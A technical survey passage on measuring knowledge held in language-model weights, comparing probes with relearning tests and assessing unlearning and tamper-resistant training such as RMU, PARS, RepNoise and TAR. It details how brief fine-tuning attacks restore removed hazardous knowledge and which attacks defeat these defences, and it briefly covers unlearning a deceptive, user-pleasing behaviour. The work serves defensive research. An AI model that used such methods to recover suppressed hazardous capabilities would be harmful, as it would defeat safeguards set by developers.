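A more direct way to limit what fine-tuning can add is to train only a few parameters. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) trained randomly chosen parameters and measured how much of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one this closed. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. These counts are upper bounds on the number needed, since a better choice of parameters might require fewer.

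At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 1,600 bits. Recording which parameters they are takes very few extra bits, because a short random seed can reproduce the choice. Identifying hand-picked parameters would take more, about 33 bits for each weight chosen from seven billion.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter with only 13 parameters, which fixed random matrices turn into changes throughout the model. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each problem, a program marks them right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a test of school maths word problems. Supervised training on written solutions reached 83% with 13 parameters, and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

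Morris and colleagues propose that supervised training makes the model store incidental details of the solutions, while a right-or-wrong mark carries at most 1 bit, about only whether the answer is correct. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) found evidence for this in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* by training an adapter on three-digit addition, both with supervised training and with right-or-wrong marks. At equal accuracy, the adapter stored about three times as much information specific to its training examples under supervised training. A tester who tried only supervised training could greatly overestimate how much information the model needed.

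The 15-point gain on GSM8K may partly reflect the test setup. Elsewhere in the same paper, the untrained model scores 88.2%, a figure taken from earlier work, and the version with 13 trained parameters scores 91.8%. Across six maths tests, the average rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% for full fine-tuning.

As one explanation, Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by giving longer answers. They tested only maths, and Qwen models may have seen similar problems during their original training. If so, the useful content in the weights may have been remembered solutions rather than a general ability to solve problems.

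Counting bits gives a firmer argument for the birth years. An adapter with thirteen 16-bit parameters holds 208 bits, while the list of years contains 2,000. By the accuracy formula in the first section, 208 bits are enough to get at most about half the 1,000 years right. If the adapter raises a model's accuracy to 90%, much of the information must have come from the original weights. This holds even if the tester trained the adapter on all 1,000 people, because the adapter is too small to memorise their birth years. So, unlike a relearning test, this test doesn't need held-out facts.

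Real adapters hold less information than their file size suggests. Tan and colleagues trained adapters to memorise random text and found that they stored 2 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter. At that rate, 13 parameters would hold 26 to 44 bits, but the smallest adapter they tested had about 12,000 parameters, so the rate may not apply to one with 13. Donoway and colleagues report that adapters eliciting knowledge start to do worse than full fine-tuning once EDL exceeds about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 1 bit or more for adapters teaching it. A lack of storage is unlikely to explain the lower threshold, since it is well below the rate Tan and colleagues measured. Donoway and colleagues leave its cause open.

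### The shortest program

EDL and parameter counts both depend on how someone brings the knowledge out. Vergara-Browne and colleagues remove this dependence by considering every possible method and taking the shortest. For a task T and a target score δ, the task complexity C(T_δ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ. C(T_δ | θ) is the length of the shortest program that does so with access to the model's weights. The information the model contains about the task is the difference:

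I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ).

For the birth years, a program without a model has to contain the list. Apart from a few lines of code, this takes 2,000 bits for a perfect score, about 1,280 for 88% and about 208 for 50%. These figures come from the accuracy formula, which gives the length of the shortest description of the list at each accuracy. A program with access to a model that was taught the list only has to run the model on the questions, so the model contains nearly 2,000 bits about the task. If the years are in the weights but the model doesn't output them when prompted, the program also needs something to recover them, such as three training examples.

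The subtraction also accounts for tasks that are easy to learn. If everyone was born in 1962, a one-line program can give all the answers without a model. C(T_δ) is then tiny, and so is the information any model can contain about the task, however well it scores.

No algorithm can compute task complexity in general, but the length of any working program is an upper bound. Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for programs that contain a prompt, an adapter or compressed training examples. A program with training examples fine-tunes the model on them before answering questions. It stores each batch in a code based on the model's probabilities just before training on that batch, much as Alice does for Bob. The program's length is therefore close to the prequential code length, except that the program must store the questions as well as the answers.

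They applied this to SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, and to versions of Olmo3 with 7 and 32 billion. Before adaptation, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the larger Olmo3 to 72.2%. A program of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs added little. For English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised the smaller Olmo3 from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a 100-point scale that measures how closely a translation matches a reference.

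A pretrained model can need far more bits to reach its best performance. The smaller Olmo3 needed about 5 million bits (625 kilobytes) to reach its best GSM8K score of 67.6%. The same methods never raised its score above 1.1% when its weights were randomly initialised. SmolLM3 kept improving up to about 6.2 gigabytes, where it scored 58.4%.

The 6.2-gigabyte program is about as large as SmolLM3 itself, whose 3 billion weights take 6 gigabytes at 16 bits each. A program that long could contain a complete replacement set of weights and never use the original ones. SmolLM3's 58.4% is therefore weak evidence that the pretrained weights already contained the skill. The 72.2% that Olmo3 reached with 545 bytes is much stronger evidence, because it is hard to imagine such a short program solving school maths problems without a model.

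Post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, raised SmolLM3's best score to 82.8%. After it, programs longer than about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) hardly improved the scores of either SmolLM3 or the smaller Olmo3. Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this as post-training making it easier to reach what the models had already learned. However, they note that post-training included the GSM8K training problems, so some of the gain may come from new learning.

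They also suggest using I(T_δ; θ) to judge whether an open-weight model is safe to release. If this quantity is low for a dangerous task, publishing the weights doesn't make the task easier. But showing that it is low would require proving that no short program exists, and experiments can only find programs. C(T_δ) is also unknown for real tasks. For example, nobody knows the shortest program that solves school maths problems without a pretrained model.

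### Short programs that are hard to find

Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the length of the finished program but not the work of finding it, and even a short program can take a lot of work to find. Morris and colleagues' adapter is only 26 bytes, but training it on GSM8K took three passes through 7,500 problems, with four answers sampled per problem on each pass, for a total of 90,000 answers.

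Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) show in *How Low Can You Go* that the effort needed to find an adapter also depends on the search method. They trained tiny adapters of the same type and length with reinforcement learning and with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores of the adapters tried so far and uses it to choose the next. For models with 7 to 8 billion weights, reinforcement learning used 101,000 sampled answers, while Bayesian optimisation needed about 2,000 on average to pass reinforcement learning's final accuracy, measured on each model's most probable answers.

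This search is feasible because similar settings of an adapter tend to produce similar scores, so each attempt helps to choose the next. Encryption is designed so that a failed attempt at guessing the key doesn't help to choose the next one. In the example from the section on recovery from weights, the developer encrypted the model's 1,000 birth years with a random 256-bit key and then destroyed the key. A program containing that key could decrypt the whole list. Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't count the code in standard software libraries, so they would count only the 256-bit key and a few lines of code. By their definition, the model contains about 1,700 bits of information about the birth years.

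The key is 256 bits long, only slightly longer than the 13-parameter adapter's 208 bits, but nobody can find it. With a secure cipher, a key with one wrong bit produces years that are no more accurate than guesses, so getting close to the right key doesn't help anyone find it. Trying all 2²⁵⁶ keys at a billion billion per second would take more than 10⁵¹ years.

Limiting the program's running time doesn't change the result, because decryption is fast with the key. Finzi and colleagues make the same point about pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short seed into a long string of random-looking bits. A short, fast program can produce such a string, so measures based on program length give it a low complexity even when they limit or penalise running time. But Finzi and colleagues prove that an observer with realistic computing power and without the seed can predict almost nothing about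 the string and finds almost no structure in it to learn.

EDL is consistent with that observer's conclusion. If a tester fine-tunes the encrypted model on 100 people, each new person still takes 2 bits to encode and the held-out loss stays at 2 bits, so EDL is 0, just as it is for a model that was never taught.

Program length is still useful because it measures how much someone would have to be told. If the developer had kept a copy of the key, a leak of 32 bytes would reveal all 1,000 birth years. An adapter like the one Morris and colleagues trained is just as easy to pass on. Once one person has run the search for it, anyone else with the model's weights can use it by copying 26 bytes.

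## Why a model can pass one test and fail the other

Probes detect almost no knowledge of hazardous biology in models treated with RMU, yet fine-tuning brings back most of the right answers. The opposite cannot happen if the two notions are defined carefully. Any knowledge a probe detects then counts as recoverable, because probing is itself a way of getting knowledge out of the weights.

### Readable implies recoverable

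The argument is short:

1. Running a model on ordinary questions and applying a probe to its activations is a procedure on the weights.
2. The procedure is cheap.
3. So whatever is readable from activations is recoverable from weights.

Collecting the activations for a probe takes little computation. A model with seven billion weights needs about 14 billion arithmetic operations per token, so running it on 1,000 questions of 20 tokens each takes about 280 trillion operations, or a few seconds on a modern graphics processor. Fine-tuning takes about three times as much computation per pass through the same text, because it also involves calculating how to adjust every weight. Anyone with enough computing power for a relearning test therefore has more than enough for a probe.

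Probing is one of the candidates for the procedure A in the definition of recovery within a budget B, so

max over A within B of [accuracy of A(θ, T) on V − accuracy of A(θ₀, T) on V] ≥ accuracy of the probe on θ − accuracy of the probe on θ₀,

where θ₀ stands for a never-taught model's weights, T for the data the tester may use and V for the held-out people. If a probe gets 70% of the held-out birth years right on the taught model and 25% on the never-taught one, the left side is at least 45 percentage points. Nothing forces the inequality the other way. The left side can be large when every probe scores 25%.

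The conclusion holds only under some conditions, one of which is that both tests get the same labelled facts. If the budget permits only arithmetic problems, a tester cannot train a probe on the birth years of 600 people, so a year could be readable with 600 labels and unrecoverable with none. This gap may be small for birth years. If some layer places people in four clearly separate groups by birth year, a tester with no labels could still find the groups, but wouldn't know which year belongs to which group. There are 24 ways to match them, so the tester would need only about 4.6 more bits of information, which three labelled people from different groups would supply.

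The probe also must not supply the answers itself, which is why the inequality uses held-out people and subtracts the never-taught model's score.

The last condition concerns computation, which can increase usable information. Suppose the weights contain an encrypted list of birth years and its key, and the layers decrypt one entry whenever a question names a person. A linear probe could then read the year from the activations, but a linear reader could not recover it from the weights file, where the encrypted years look like random numbers. The procedures allowed on the weights must therefore include running the model. This requirement is mild, but it rules out defining recoverability as whatever a simple reader can extract from the file.

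The ordering also applies only to the two definitions. Particular tests may not follow it, because a relearning test is a single procedure and can miss knowledge that another procedure would recover. The table lists what each pair of results could mean. "Above" means clearly above a never-taught model's score on held-out people, and "equal" means no different from that score.

| Probe | Relearning test | Possible explanations |
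|---|---|---|
| Above | Above | The weights hold the knowledge and ordinary questions bring it into the activations. If the model doesn't answer correctly, something near the output suppresses it. |
| Equal | Above | The weights hold the knowledge, but ordinary questions don't bring it into the activations, or they do so in a form the probe can't read. |
| Above | Equal | One of the tests is wrong. Either the probe's score has another source, or the fine-tuning failed to bring out knowledge that is there. |
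| Equal | Equal | The knowledge is absent, or the weights hold it in a form that neither test reaches. |

### Scrambled activations

RMU is the clearest case of knowledge that is unreadable but recoverable. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, write its loss in a form equivalent to

α_f · average‖h(forget) − c·u‖² + α_r · average‖h(retain) − h₀(retain)‖².

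Here h is the activations at a chosen layer, h₀ is the original model's activations at that layer, u is a random direction of length 1, and c is the distance along u. The α_f term pulls the activations on every text in the forget set towards the same point, c·u. The α_r term keeps the activations on other texts close to h₀.

If this training worked perfectly on the birth years, a question about Tova Lindqvist would produce the same activations at the chosen layer as a question about anyone else on the list. Later layers compute only from those activations, so no probe at that layer or any later one could distinguish Tova's birth year from another person's.

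The loss is computed from activations at the chosen layer, which weights in higher layers can't affect. The gradient for those weights is therefore exactly zero, and anything stored in them stays as the original training left it. The lower layers have to change their activations on texts from the forget set while leaving activations on everything else alone. They can do this by detecting the topic and shifting the activations strongly towards c·u, without changing what the model has stored about anyone.

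This explains why retraining on some facts restores others. When a tester trains the model to answer questions about 800 of the people, the model can succeed only if their activations differ from one another again, so training weakens the push. Because the push responds to the topic rather than to individual names, it also weakens for the remaining 200. Training on arithmetic problems undoes RMU as well, which is harder to explain because arithmetic shouldn't set off the detection. Perhaps the detection is so fragile that almost any further change to the weights disrupts it.

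Dang and colleagues have evidence for such a detector. They found that a single word from the forget set can disrupt an unlearned model's answer to an unrelated, harmless question. In the running example, a user who asked the model to proofread a letter to Tova Lindqvist might get a garbled reply. They compare this to triggering a backdoor and conclude that unlearning hides the target knowledge. They propose adding small random noise to the activations on retain texts during unlearning. This makes the model less sensitive to forget-set words in ordinary questions, but it doesn't remove any knowledge.

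They extend the account to methods such as NPO, which directly lower the probability of the forgotten text. They calculate that small random noise in the activations raises the loss on that text, assuming the loss is locally convex. Since NPO raises the same loss, they treat its effect as noise too. But the calculation doesn't show that a higher loss implies noise, because the loss can rise in many ways without it, for example if the output layer gives the right answers lower scores.

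*Representational Inertia* (Sharma and Trivedi, 2026) tests the upper layers more directly. It runs an original model and a fine-tuned version on the same input, copies the original's activations at one layer into the fine-tuned model, and lets that model's remaining layers finish the computation. With unlearned models, this brings the forgotten knowledge back, so the upper layers can still use the original activations. But the copied activations may already contain the answer, and then the upper layers only have to pass it on. The result is stronger evidence about the unlearned weights when the activations are copied at an early layer, where the original model has contributed less. The method alone is also no threat to a released model, because it requires the original, and an attacker who has the original doesn't need the unlearned version.

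### Facts that only certain inputs reach

Knowledge can be unreadable even in a model that has not undergone unlearning. In an early paper in their series, from 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li trained small language models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences, which always gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work in that order. The person's full name appeared only at the start. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half the people and tested them with questions about the other half.

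The models had memorised the biographies almost perfectly, predicting the start of each fact from the preceding text with more than 99% accuracy. Yet after fine-tuning they answered only 9.7% of the questions about the other half correctly. Birth dates, at 33%, account for 5.5 of those 9.7 points, so average accuracy on the other facts was even lower. The researchers tried many fine-tuning settings, and neither a larger model nor more passes through the biographies helped.

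The researchers found the reason by using a nearly linear probe to predict the employer at several positions in the biographies. The probe was right about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. Always guessing the most common employer would be right 1.5% of the time. The models had evidently linked the employer to everything that preceded it, such as the birth date and university, instead of to the person's name. Training did not discourage this, because the employer always came after the same details, and those details identify a person as well as a name does.

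Varying the training text changed this.

| Biographies per person | Employer, read just after the name | Questions about held-out people |
|---|---|---|
| One | about 2% | 9.7% |
| Five, in different words but the same order | 5.5% | 41% |
| Five, in different words and shuffled order | 99.9% | 96.6% |

When the sentences are shuffled, only the name reliably comes before the employer, so the models learn to predict the employer from the name.

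When a model is trained on only one biography per person, the employers are in the weights but fail both tests. A probe can't read someone's employer from the activations on an ordinary question about it, and retraining on other people doesn't recover it. But someone who typed the name and let the model continue would probably get the whole memorised biography, including the employer. Both probing and Deeb and Roger's design therefore give a false negative here. If the developer in the running example had written one fixed biography for each of the 1,000 people, with the birth year in the last sentence, retraining on 800 might have left accuracy on the other 200 at 25% even though the weights held the entire list. The sentences the developer actually used are safer because they put the year next to the name and vary the wording.

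Large models are probably less prone to this failure. Allen-Zhu and Li added varied biographies of another 100,000 people to the training text without changing the text about the original people. Accuracy on questions about the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Apparently, a model that learns from varied text to attach facts to names also does so for people described only once. Adding ordinary encyclopedia and book text didn't help, so the varied text has to resemble the rest. A model might still memorise a rare document in an unusual format without being able to answer questions about it.

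Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, distinguish learning a fact from learning to answer a particular form of request. They fine-tuned a small model on invented facts written only as statements. It completed the statements correctly for 98.7% of birth years and 98.3% of capitals. When the request looked like a list entry ("- Capital of X:"), it was right for 34.4% of birth years and 0.2% of capitals. A second model learned the tested facts from identical text, but had earlier seen different facts in five forms of request, none of them a list. It scored 98.2% and 97.0% on the list form. Training the statement-only model on the capitals for four times as long left its score on the list form at zero.

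The missing capitals were already in the weights. Jang and colleagues replaced the activations just before the answer in a list request with those from the matching statement, and accuracy on capitals rose from zero to 96.3%. This result alone doesn't show that the capitals came from the weights, because the replacement activations could have contained them. But adding a single fixed direction raised accuracy on capitals to 91.0%, and that direction couldn't have supplied anyone's capital because it was derived from a model trained on birth years.

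These results give some reason to trust relearning tests, because practice with a form of request carries over to facts that never appeared in that form. Practice with wrong answers also helped. Models that had first seen unrelated countries paired with the wrong capitals later answered 68.1% of requests in two new forms, compared with 1.2% for models that had seen only statements. But in these experiments the models practiced before or while learning the facts, whereas in a relearning test, as in the biography experiment, the practice comes afterwards.

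Whether fine-tuning recovers a stored fact may depend on how varied the fine-tuning questions are. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (Xu and Chen, 2025) shows that fine-tuning such a model can make facts accessible even when they are absent from the fine-tuning data, provided the data covers enough of the wordings through which the model first learned that kind of fact. With too little coverage, the facts stay stored but inaccessible. A tester who fine-tunes on questions about 800 people, all with the same wording, may therefore recover fewer facts than one who uses ten wordings for 80 people.

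The direction of the question also matters. Later in their series, Allen-Zhu and Li found that models can almost never name a person from that person's attributes, even when they have stored those attributes perfectly. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that models can recognise the answers to such reversed questions when shown them, which suggests that the difficulty is in recall. A tester can therefore ask the model to judge proposed answers, as with the probes that score candidates.

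Reinforcement learning can also improve recall. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that rewarding a model for its own rare correct answers makes facts it already holds easier to recall without adding new ones. The method requires the model to produce the right answer occasionally. With only four possible birth years, a model that never learned them would still guess correctly a quarter of the time, so the tester would again have to score the model on held-out people.

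### Why the two tests can fail together

In the biography experiments, the results of probing and fine-tuning were far from independent. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained a probe on prompts containing only a person's name. Its accuracy closely matched that of the fine-tuned models on questions, and fine-tuning failed where the probe did. If a tester gets 25% from both the probe and the retrained model, the two results may therefore not be independent evidence that the knowledge is absent.

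In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) found a similar link in eleven ordinary open-weight models, for 70 kinds of real fact. They took a relation the model already knew, such as which continent a place is in, and gave each answer a meaningless label, so every European place became "crab" and every Asian one "zebra". They fine-tuned the model on some places without explaining the rule, then asked about the rest. A model that has learned "crab" for Paris can label Munich correctly only by using what it knows about where Munich is.

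The success of this fine-tuning correlated strongly with whether a linear probe could read the original fact from the model beforehand. Within each model, the correlation across the 70 relations was between 0.87 and 0.92. It was still between 0.70 and 0.82 after controlling for how well the model recalled the facts, how often their subjects appeared in training text, and the numbers of examples and answers. The model could state some facts that fine-tuning couldn't build on. Mehri and Schütze call these facts inert.

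A relearning test checks for the original answers instead of new labels, so the result doesn't transfer exactly. But if retraining on some people works by teaching the model to use a pattern shared by everyone's activations, it will tend to miss the same people as a linear probe. This overlap need not hold with RMU, because the fine-tuning changes the activations themselves. For knowledge that the original training stored awkwardly, a failed relearning test adds less evidence to a failed probe than it seems to. Other procedures, such as letting the model continue from the start of a likely source text, may be more informative.

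### Training against the probe

A developer can also make knowledge unreadable on purpose. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* introduces a method called PARS, which trains a model to defeat the text-generating probes described earlier. It minimises

L(forget) + α·L(retain) − β·L(probe),

where L(forget) is the NPO loss, L(retain) is the ordinary loss on the retain set, and L(probe) is the average loss of the best available probes at several chosen layers. The probes learn to reproduce the forget set from the activations, and the model learns to make even the best of them fail. The minus sign means that a worse probe lowers the total. For the news articles of MUSE-News, the researchers used four layers near the end of a 32-layer model.

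PARS reduced what the probes could read. When the models were asked about a stag party, a probe could still detect the party in three other unlearned models, but it recovered only "2 Silicon Valley techies" from the PARS model's activations. The researchers then fine-tuned each unlearned model on text from the forget set for 75 steps. The table gives the scores for reproducing news passages and answering questions about the news before and after this fine-tuning.

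| Model | Passages, before | Passages, after | Questions, before | Questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no unlearning | 56.3 | not given | 63.7 | not given |
| Gradient difference | 22.5 | 73.2 | 53.4 | 57.1 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 | 41.3 | 50.1 |
| SAM, a version of NPO meant to resist relearning | 0.0 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 50.1 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 45.3 |

PARS resisted relearning better than the other methods, but a brief relearning run still raised its score for reproducing the passages from near zero to nearly half the original. (The paper reports a 61% advantage over SAM on passages, but the scores in its table give 35%.) The advantage disappeared on TOFU, which tests knowledge of invented authors. PARS scored lower than NPO before relearning, at 13.0 against 18.6, but both scored 20.4 afterwards.

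The experiment can't establish that the weights still held the articles in a form the probes couldn't read, because the fine-tuning text came from the same forget set as the test. After relearning, the gradient-difference model scored 73.2 on the passages, well above the original model's 56.3, so at least part of its score must be new learning. A model never trained on the articles might also have reached 26.8 after the same 75 steps, but nobody has reported that comparison. Without it, we can't tell whether PARS removed more than NPO or only made the model slower to learn.

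There are still good reasons to doubt that training against probes removes knowledge from the weights. The loss depends on the weights only through the model's activations and outputs on the training texts. Weights that are inactive on those texts, like those of the neuron with the stored list in an earlier section, receive no gradient and can keep whatever information they contain. A model can also satisfy the loss by encoding the same information in a way that this kind of probe can't use, or in layers without a probe. The PARS model also still produced the answers. When the researchers sampled 64 answers to each question about the news, its leakage score was 80.6, compared with 96.4 for the original model.

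### Hidden only at the output

The opposite arrangement leaves the inner activations intact and changes only how the model uses them. Deeb and Roger built such a model to test whether retraining can recover knowledge that is certainly present. They fine-tuned a model on random birthdays with the second half of its layers frozen, so only the first half could store them, and stopped at 98% accuracy. They then froze the first half and trained the second half with gradient difference to unlearn some of the birthdays. The retain set was other people's random birthdays, so the training had to suppress particular people's birthdays rather than all birthdays.

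Accuracy fell to 35% on the hidden birthdays but was 82% on the birthdays to be kept. Retraining on some of the hidden birthdays quickly brought accuracy on the others back to 83%.

The first half of the model was frozen during unlearning, so the activations halfway through stayed the same. The original second half had turned those activations into the right year 98% of the time, and it would do so again if someone put it back. The years were therefore still readable from the activations, at least by a reader as complex as half a language model. A linear probe might also have read them, but the way the model was built doesn't guarantee that.

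Because the first half still held all the information, the experiment also indicates how much a successful relearning test can miss. By the accuracy formula, an accuracy of 98% corresponds to 1.83 bits per person, 35% to 0.04 and 83% to 1.07. Retraining therefore recovered a little under 60% of the information in the first half. Some of the loss may be due to general damage to the second half, since accuracy on the birthdays the model was supposed to keep had dropped to about the same level.

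Unlearning a behaviour can be similarly shallow. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, trained models to stop affirming a user's mistakes when a prompt told them to please the user. Afterwards, probes could still detect the pressure to please in the activations, and ten fine-tuning steps could restore most of the behaviour. The same steps were far less effective on questions where the original model had never given in, so they were not simply teaching the behaviour quickly from scratch. The probes detected the situation that used to trigger the behaviour, which a model must recognise to handle it honestly, so detecting it in the activations does not show that unlearning failed.

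### When the probe succeeds and relearning fails

Suppose a probe correctly reads 70% of the held-out birth years, but the model scores 25% on the same people after retraining. The ordering argument implies that one of the tests must be wrong.

Running the same probing procedure on a model that was never taught the knowledge reveals most faults in the probing, because those faults will inflate that model's score too.

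If the probe passes this check, the knowledge is recoverable by definition, and the relearning test has produced a false negative. A wrong learning rate or a damaged model can cause this. To address it, the tester can make fine-tuning more like probing by freezing the model and training only a new four-option output layer on the activations where the probe worked. This is the same procedure as a linear probe, so it should give the same score. The tester can then unfreeze more of the model and see at what point the answers disappear.

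The birth dates in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments come close to a real example. In the models trained on one biography each, the probe identified the month of birth at the word just before the date with 100% accuracy, but the fine-tuned models gave the right date for only 33% of the held-out people. The two figures aren't fully comparable, since a month is easier to get right than a complete date, and the probe read the biography's own sentence while the fine-tuned models had to answer a question. But the original model could complete the sentence, so the dates were in the weights even though fine-tuning on questions failed to recover most of them.

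## Tamper-resistant training: knowledge absent or recovery obstructed

Brief fine-tuning can undo most unlearning, which is a serious problem for a developer who wants to publish a model's weights. Tamper-resistant training tries to make the model's safeguards withstand deliberate retraining. It can succeed by removing the targeted knowledge from the weights, or by leaving it there and making fine-tuning work badly. Either way, the model scores poorly on questions about that knowledge after an attack, so a poor score doesn't show whether the knowledge is still in the weights.

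A reference model that was never taught the facts helps to distinguish absent knowledge from obstructed recovery. If a defended model relearns the facts much faster than the reference learns them, that suggests the knowledge is still there. But suppose the reference memorises the 1,000 birth years in 500 steps and the defended model still hasn't learned them after 5,000. Absence can't explain this, because a model that merely lacks a fact can learn it in the ordinary way. Something is obstructing the training, and the birth years may or may not still be in the weights.

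### Turning activations into noise

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, tried to strip harmful information from the activations. Their method, RepNoise, minimises

L(harmless) + α·N(harmful) − β·L(harmful),

where L is the ordinary prediction loss and N measures how far the activations on harmful texts are from random Gaussian noise. The L terms keep the model good at harmless text and make it bad at harmful text. On their own they change mainly the last layers, so Rosati and colleagues added N and applied it layer by layer.

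They justify this with a theorem that, in a simplified model of training, the weights hardest to fine-tune towards harmful text are those whose activations have the least mutual information with the input. However, Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost surely produce different activations in a standard language model, so the activations still identify the prompt. N also compares a collection of activations with a collection of random numbers. Activations can look random as a collection even if each one depends entirely on its text, as encrypted messages do. A low N therefore means that simple readers will extract little, but a better reader might extract more.

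To test the method, Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on harmful questions and answers and had a classifier score the results for harmfulness. These are the scores at the lowest of their three learning rates.

| Starting model | Before the attack | After 1,000 examples | After 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| Random weights | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
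| RepNoise without the noise term | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

The model with random weights started with no knowledge, not even of English, and still reached 0.86. Rosati and colleagues reject it as a control because it simply learned to mimic the harmful text. But its result shows that a lack of knowledge doesn't keep the score down, so removing knowledge can't explain why RepNoise stayed at 0.12. RepNoise must have obstructed the fine-tuning. The obstruction was selective, since the defended model learned five harmless writing tasks as well as the undefended one did.

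In another experiment that supports this conclusion, they repeated the defence with some layers frozen. Freezing the lowest layers destroyed the defence, but with the top twelve of the 32 layers frozen, the score after 10,000 examples was 0.13, almost the same as before. Those twelve layers still held whatever the original training had put there, so the resistance can't have depended on removing it.

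Rosati and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict whether a text was harmful, and these did worse on the RepNoise model than on the original. For the birth years, the equivalent would be predicting whether a question concerns someone on the list, not reading that person's year. The result is evidence about how well the activations indicate a topic, but it doesn't settle whether the answers are readable.

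The RepNoise team also reported that higher learning rates and more data could defeat the defence, as could harmful questions from a different collection. Ordinary training on one of the harmless tasks weakened it too, so that a light attack afterwards brought the score to 0.27 instead of 0.08. Deeb and Roger then took a model that the RepNoise team had supplied and applied their own test, retraining it on some facts and asking about others. After an extensive search over learning rates and training lengths, its accuracy on the held-out facts matched the best they could get by fine-tuning the original model. This result gives no sign that RepNoise removed anything, though testing a model that was never taught the facts would show how many of the answers could be guessed.

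Descriptions of the method still tend to repeat its aim rather than report what the experiments showed. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes RepNoise as removing actionable information from the activations, so that attackers with the weights can hardly recover it. The experiments support only the narrower claim that fine-tuning of the kind and strength the developers anticipated makes little progress toward recovering that information.

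### Rehearsing the attack

A developer can also train directly against fine-tuning. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method called TAR that simulates attacks during training. It starts from a model that has already gone through some form of unlearning. At each of 750 steps, it fine-tunes a temporary copy as an attacker might, for up to 64 steps, and measures how the copy behaves on hazardous text. It then adjusts the real model so that the next copy will do worse. In symbols, it minimises

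λ₁ · average of R(attack(θ)) + λ₂ · L(retain),

where attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, R is low when the attack has failed, and L(retain) keeps the model's predictions and activations on harmless text close to what they were. Computing exactly how a change in θ affects the result of 64 training steps would be very expensive. TAR therefore works out which change would help at the attacked weights and applies it to the starting weights.

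Tamirisa and colleagues got better results when R rewarded uncertainty than when it rewarded making the attacker's loss as high as possible. With the high-loss version, the model learned to make the loss rise sharply in the first few steps of an attack and fall again later. Rewarding uncertainty means training the model to spread probability as evenly as possible over the options. With four birth years, that would be 25% for each, the same answer a never-taught model gives. But R depends only on what the model outputs after the attacks that the developer simulated. If those attacks don't bring out a list, the list has no effect on R, so training creates no pressure to erase it.

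The attacker's loss is further evidence that, as with RepNoise, the resistance goes beyond what a lack of knowledge would produce. In one attack of 1,000 steps on biology text, the loss stopped improving after about 200 steps and never fell below 7. Against an ordinary unlearning method, the same attack needed fewer than 20 steps to reach the range where knowledge usually returns. If the loss is in nats, as is usual, 7 corresponds to choosing each token (a word or piece of a word) from about 1,100 equally likely options. A model with no knowledge of biology that could still write English would have a much lower loss, because most of the words in a biology paper are ordinary ones.

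In their 2024 preprint, Tamirisa and colleagues described safeguards that survive "thousands of steps" of fine-tuning, and they tested up to 5,000. In the final version, published in 2025, they claim only hundreds, and their attacks use 500 steps by default. Without a defence, Llama 3 8B answered 70.5% of the hazardous biology questions correctly. With TAR, it answered 28.1% correctly before the attacks and an average of 35.2% after 26 different attacks. A model treated with RMU, the method that scrambles activations, went from 31.2% before the attacks to 64.9% after them.

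Accuracy after the 26 attacks averaged 35.2% but varied widely. Eighteen attacks left it at 30% or less, six raised it above 50%, and the most successful raised it to 68%. The average is a reasonable summary for a developer who wants to know how well a typical attacker will do, but the best attack matters far more than the others' failures for deciding whether the knowledge is in the weights. Some of the 68% could be new learning, but a few hundred steps are unlikely to have taught the model nearly everything the original had learned about the subject.

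The results for chemistry and computer security were better. None of 24 attacks raised accuracy above 38% in chemistry or 36% in computer security, compared with 47.8% and 46.4% for the undefended model. However, the training lowered accuracy on general knowledge by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

TAR was weak against fine-tuning methods that train only a small set of parameters, and against some learning rates outside the range of the simulated attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues show that developers can fix such weaknesses by adding the missing attack to the simulation. This strengthens the defence, but the need for it confirms that TAR obstructs particular recovery procedures rather than removing the knowledge.

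### Moving the weights

Small image classifiers allow a cleaner experiment, because it is feasible to train the never-taught model. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) trained a network to sort photographs into ten classes and then made it forget 500 pictures of aeroplanes. They chose atypical pictures because a network recognises a typical aeroplane whether or not it has seen that photograph, so success on typical pictures would not show that the network had retained anything about them. A network retrained without the atypical pictures classified about half of them correctly.

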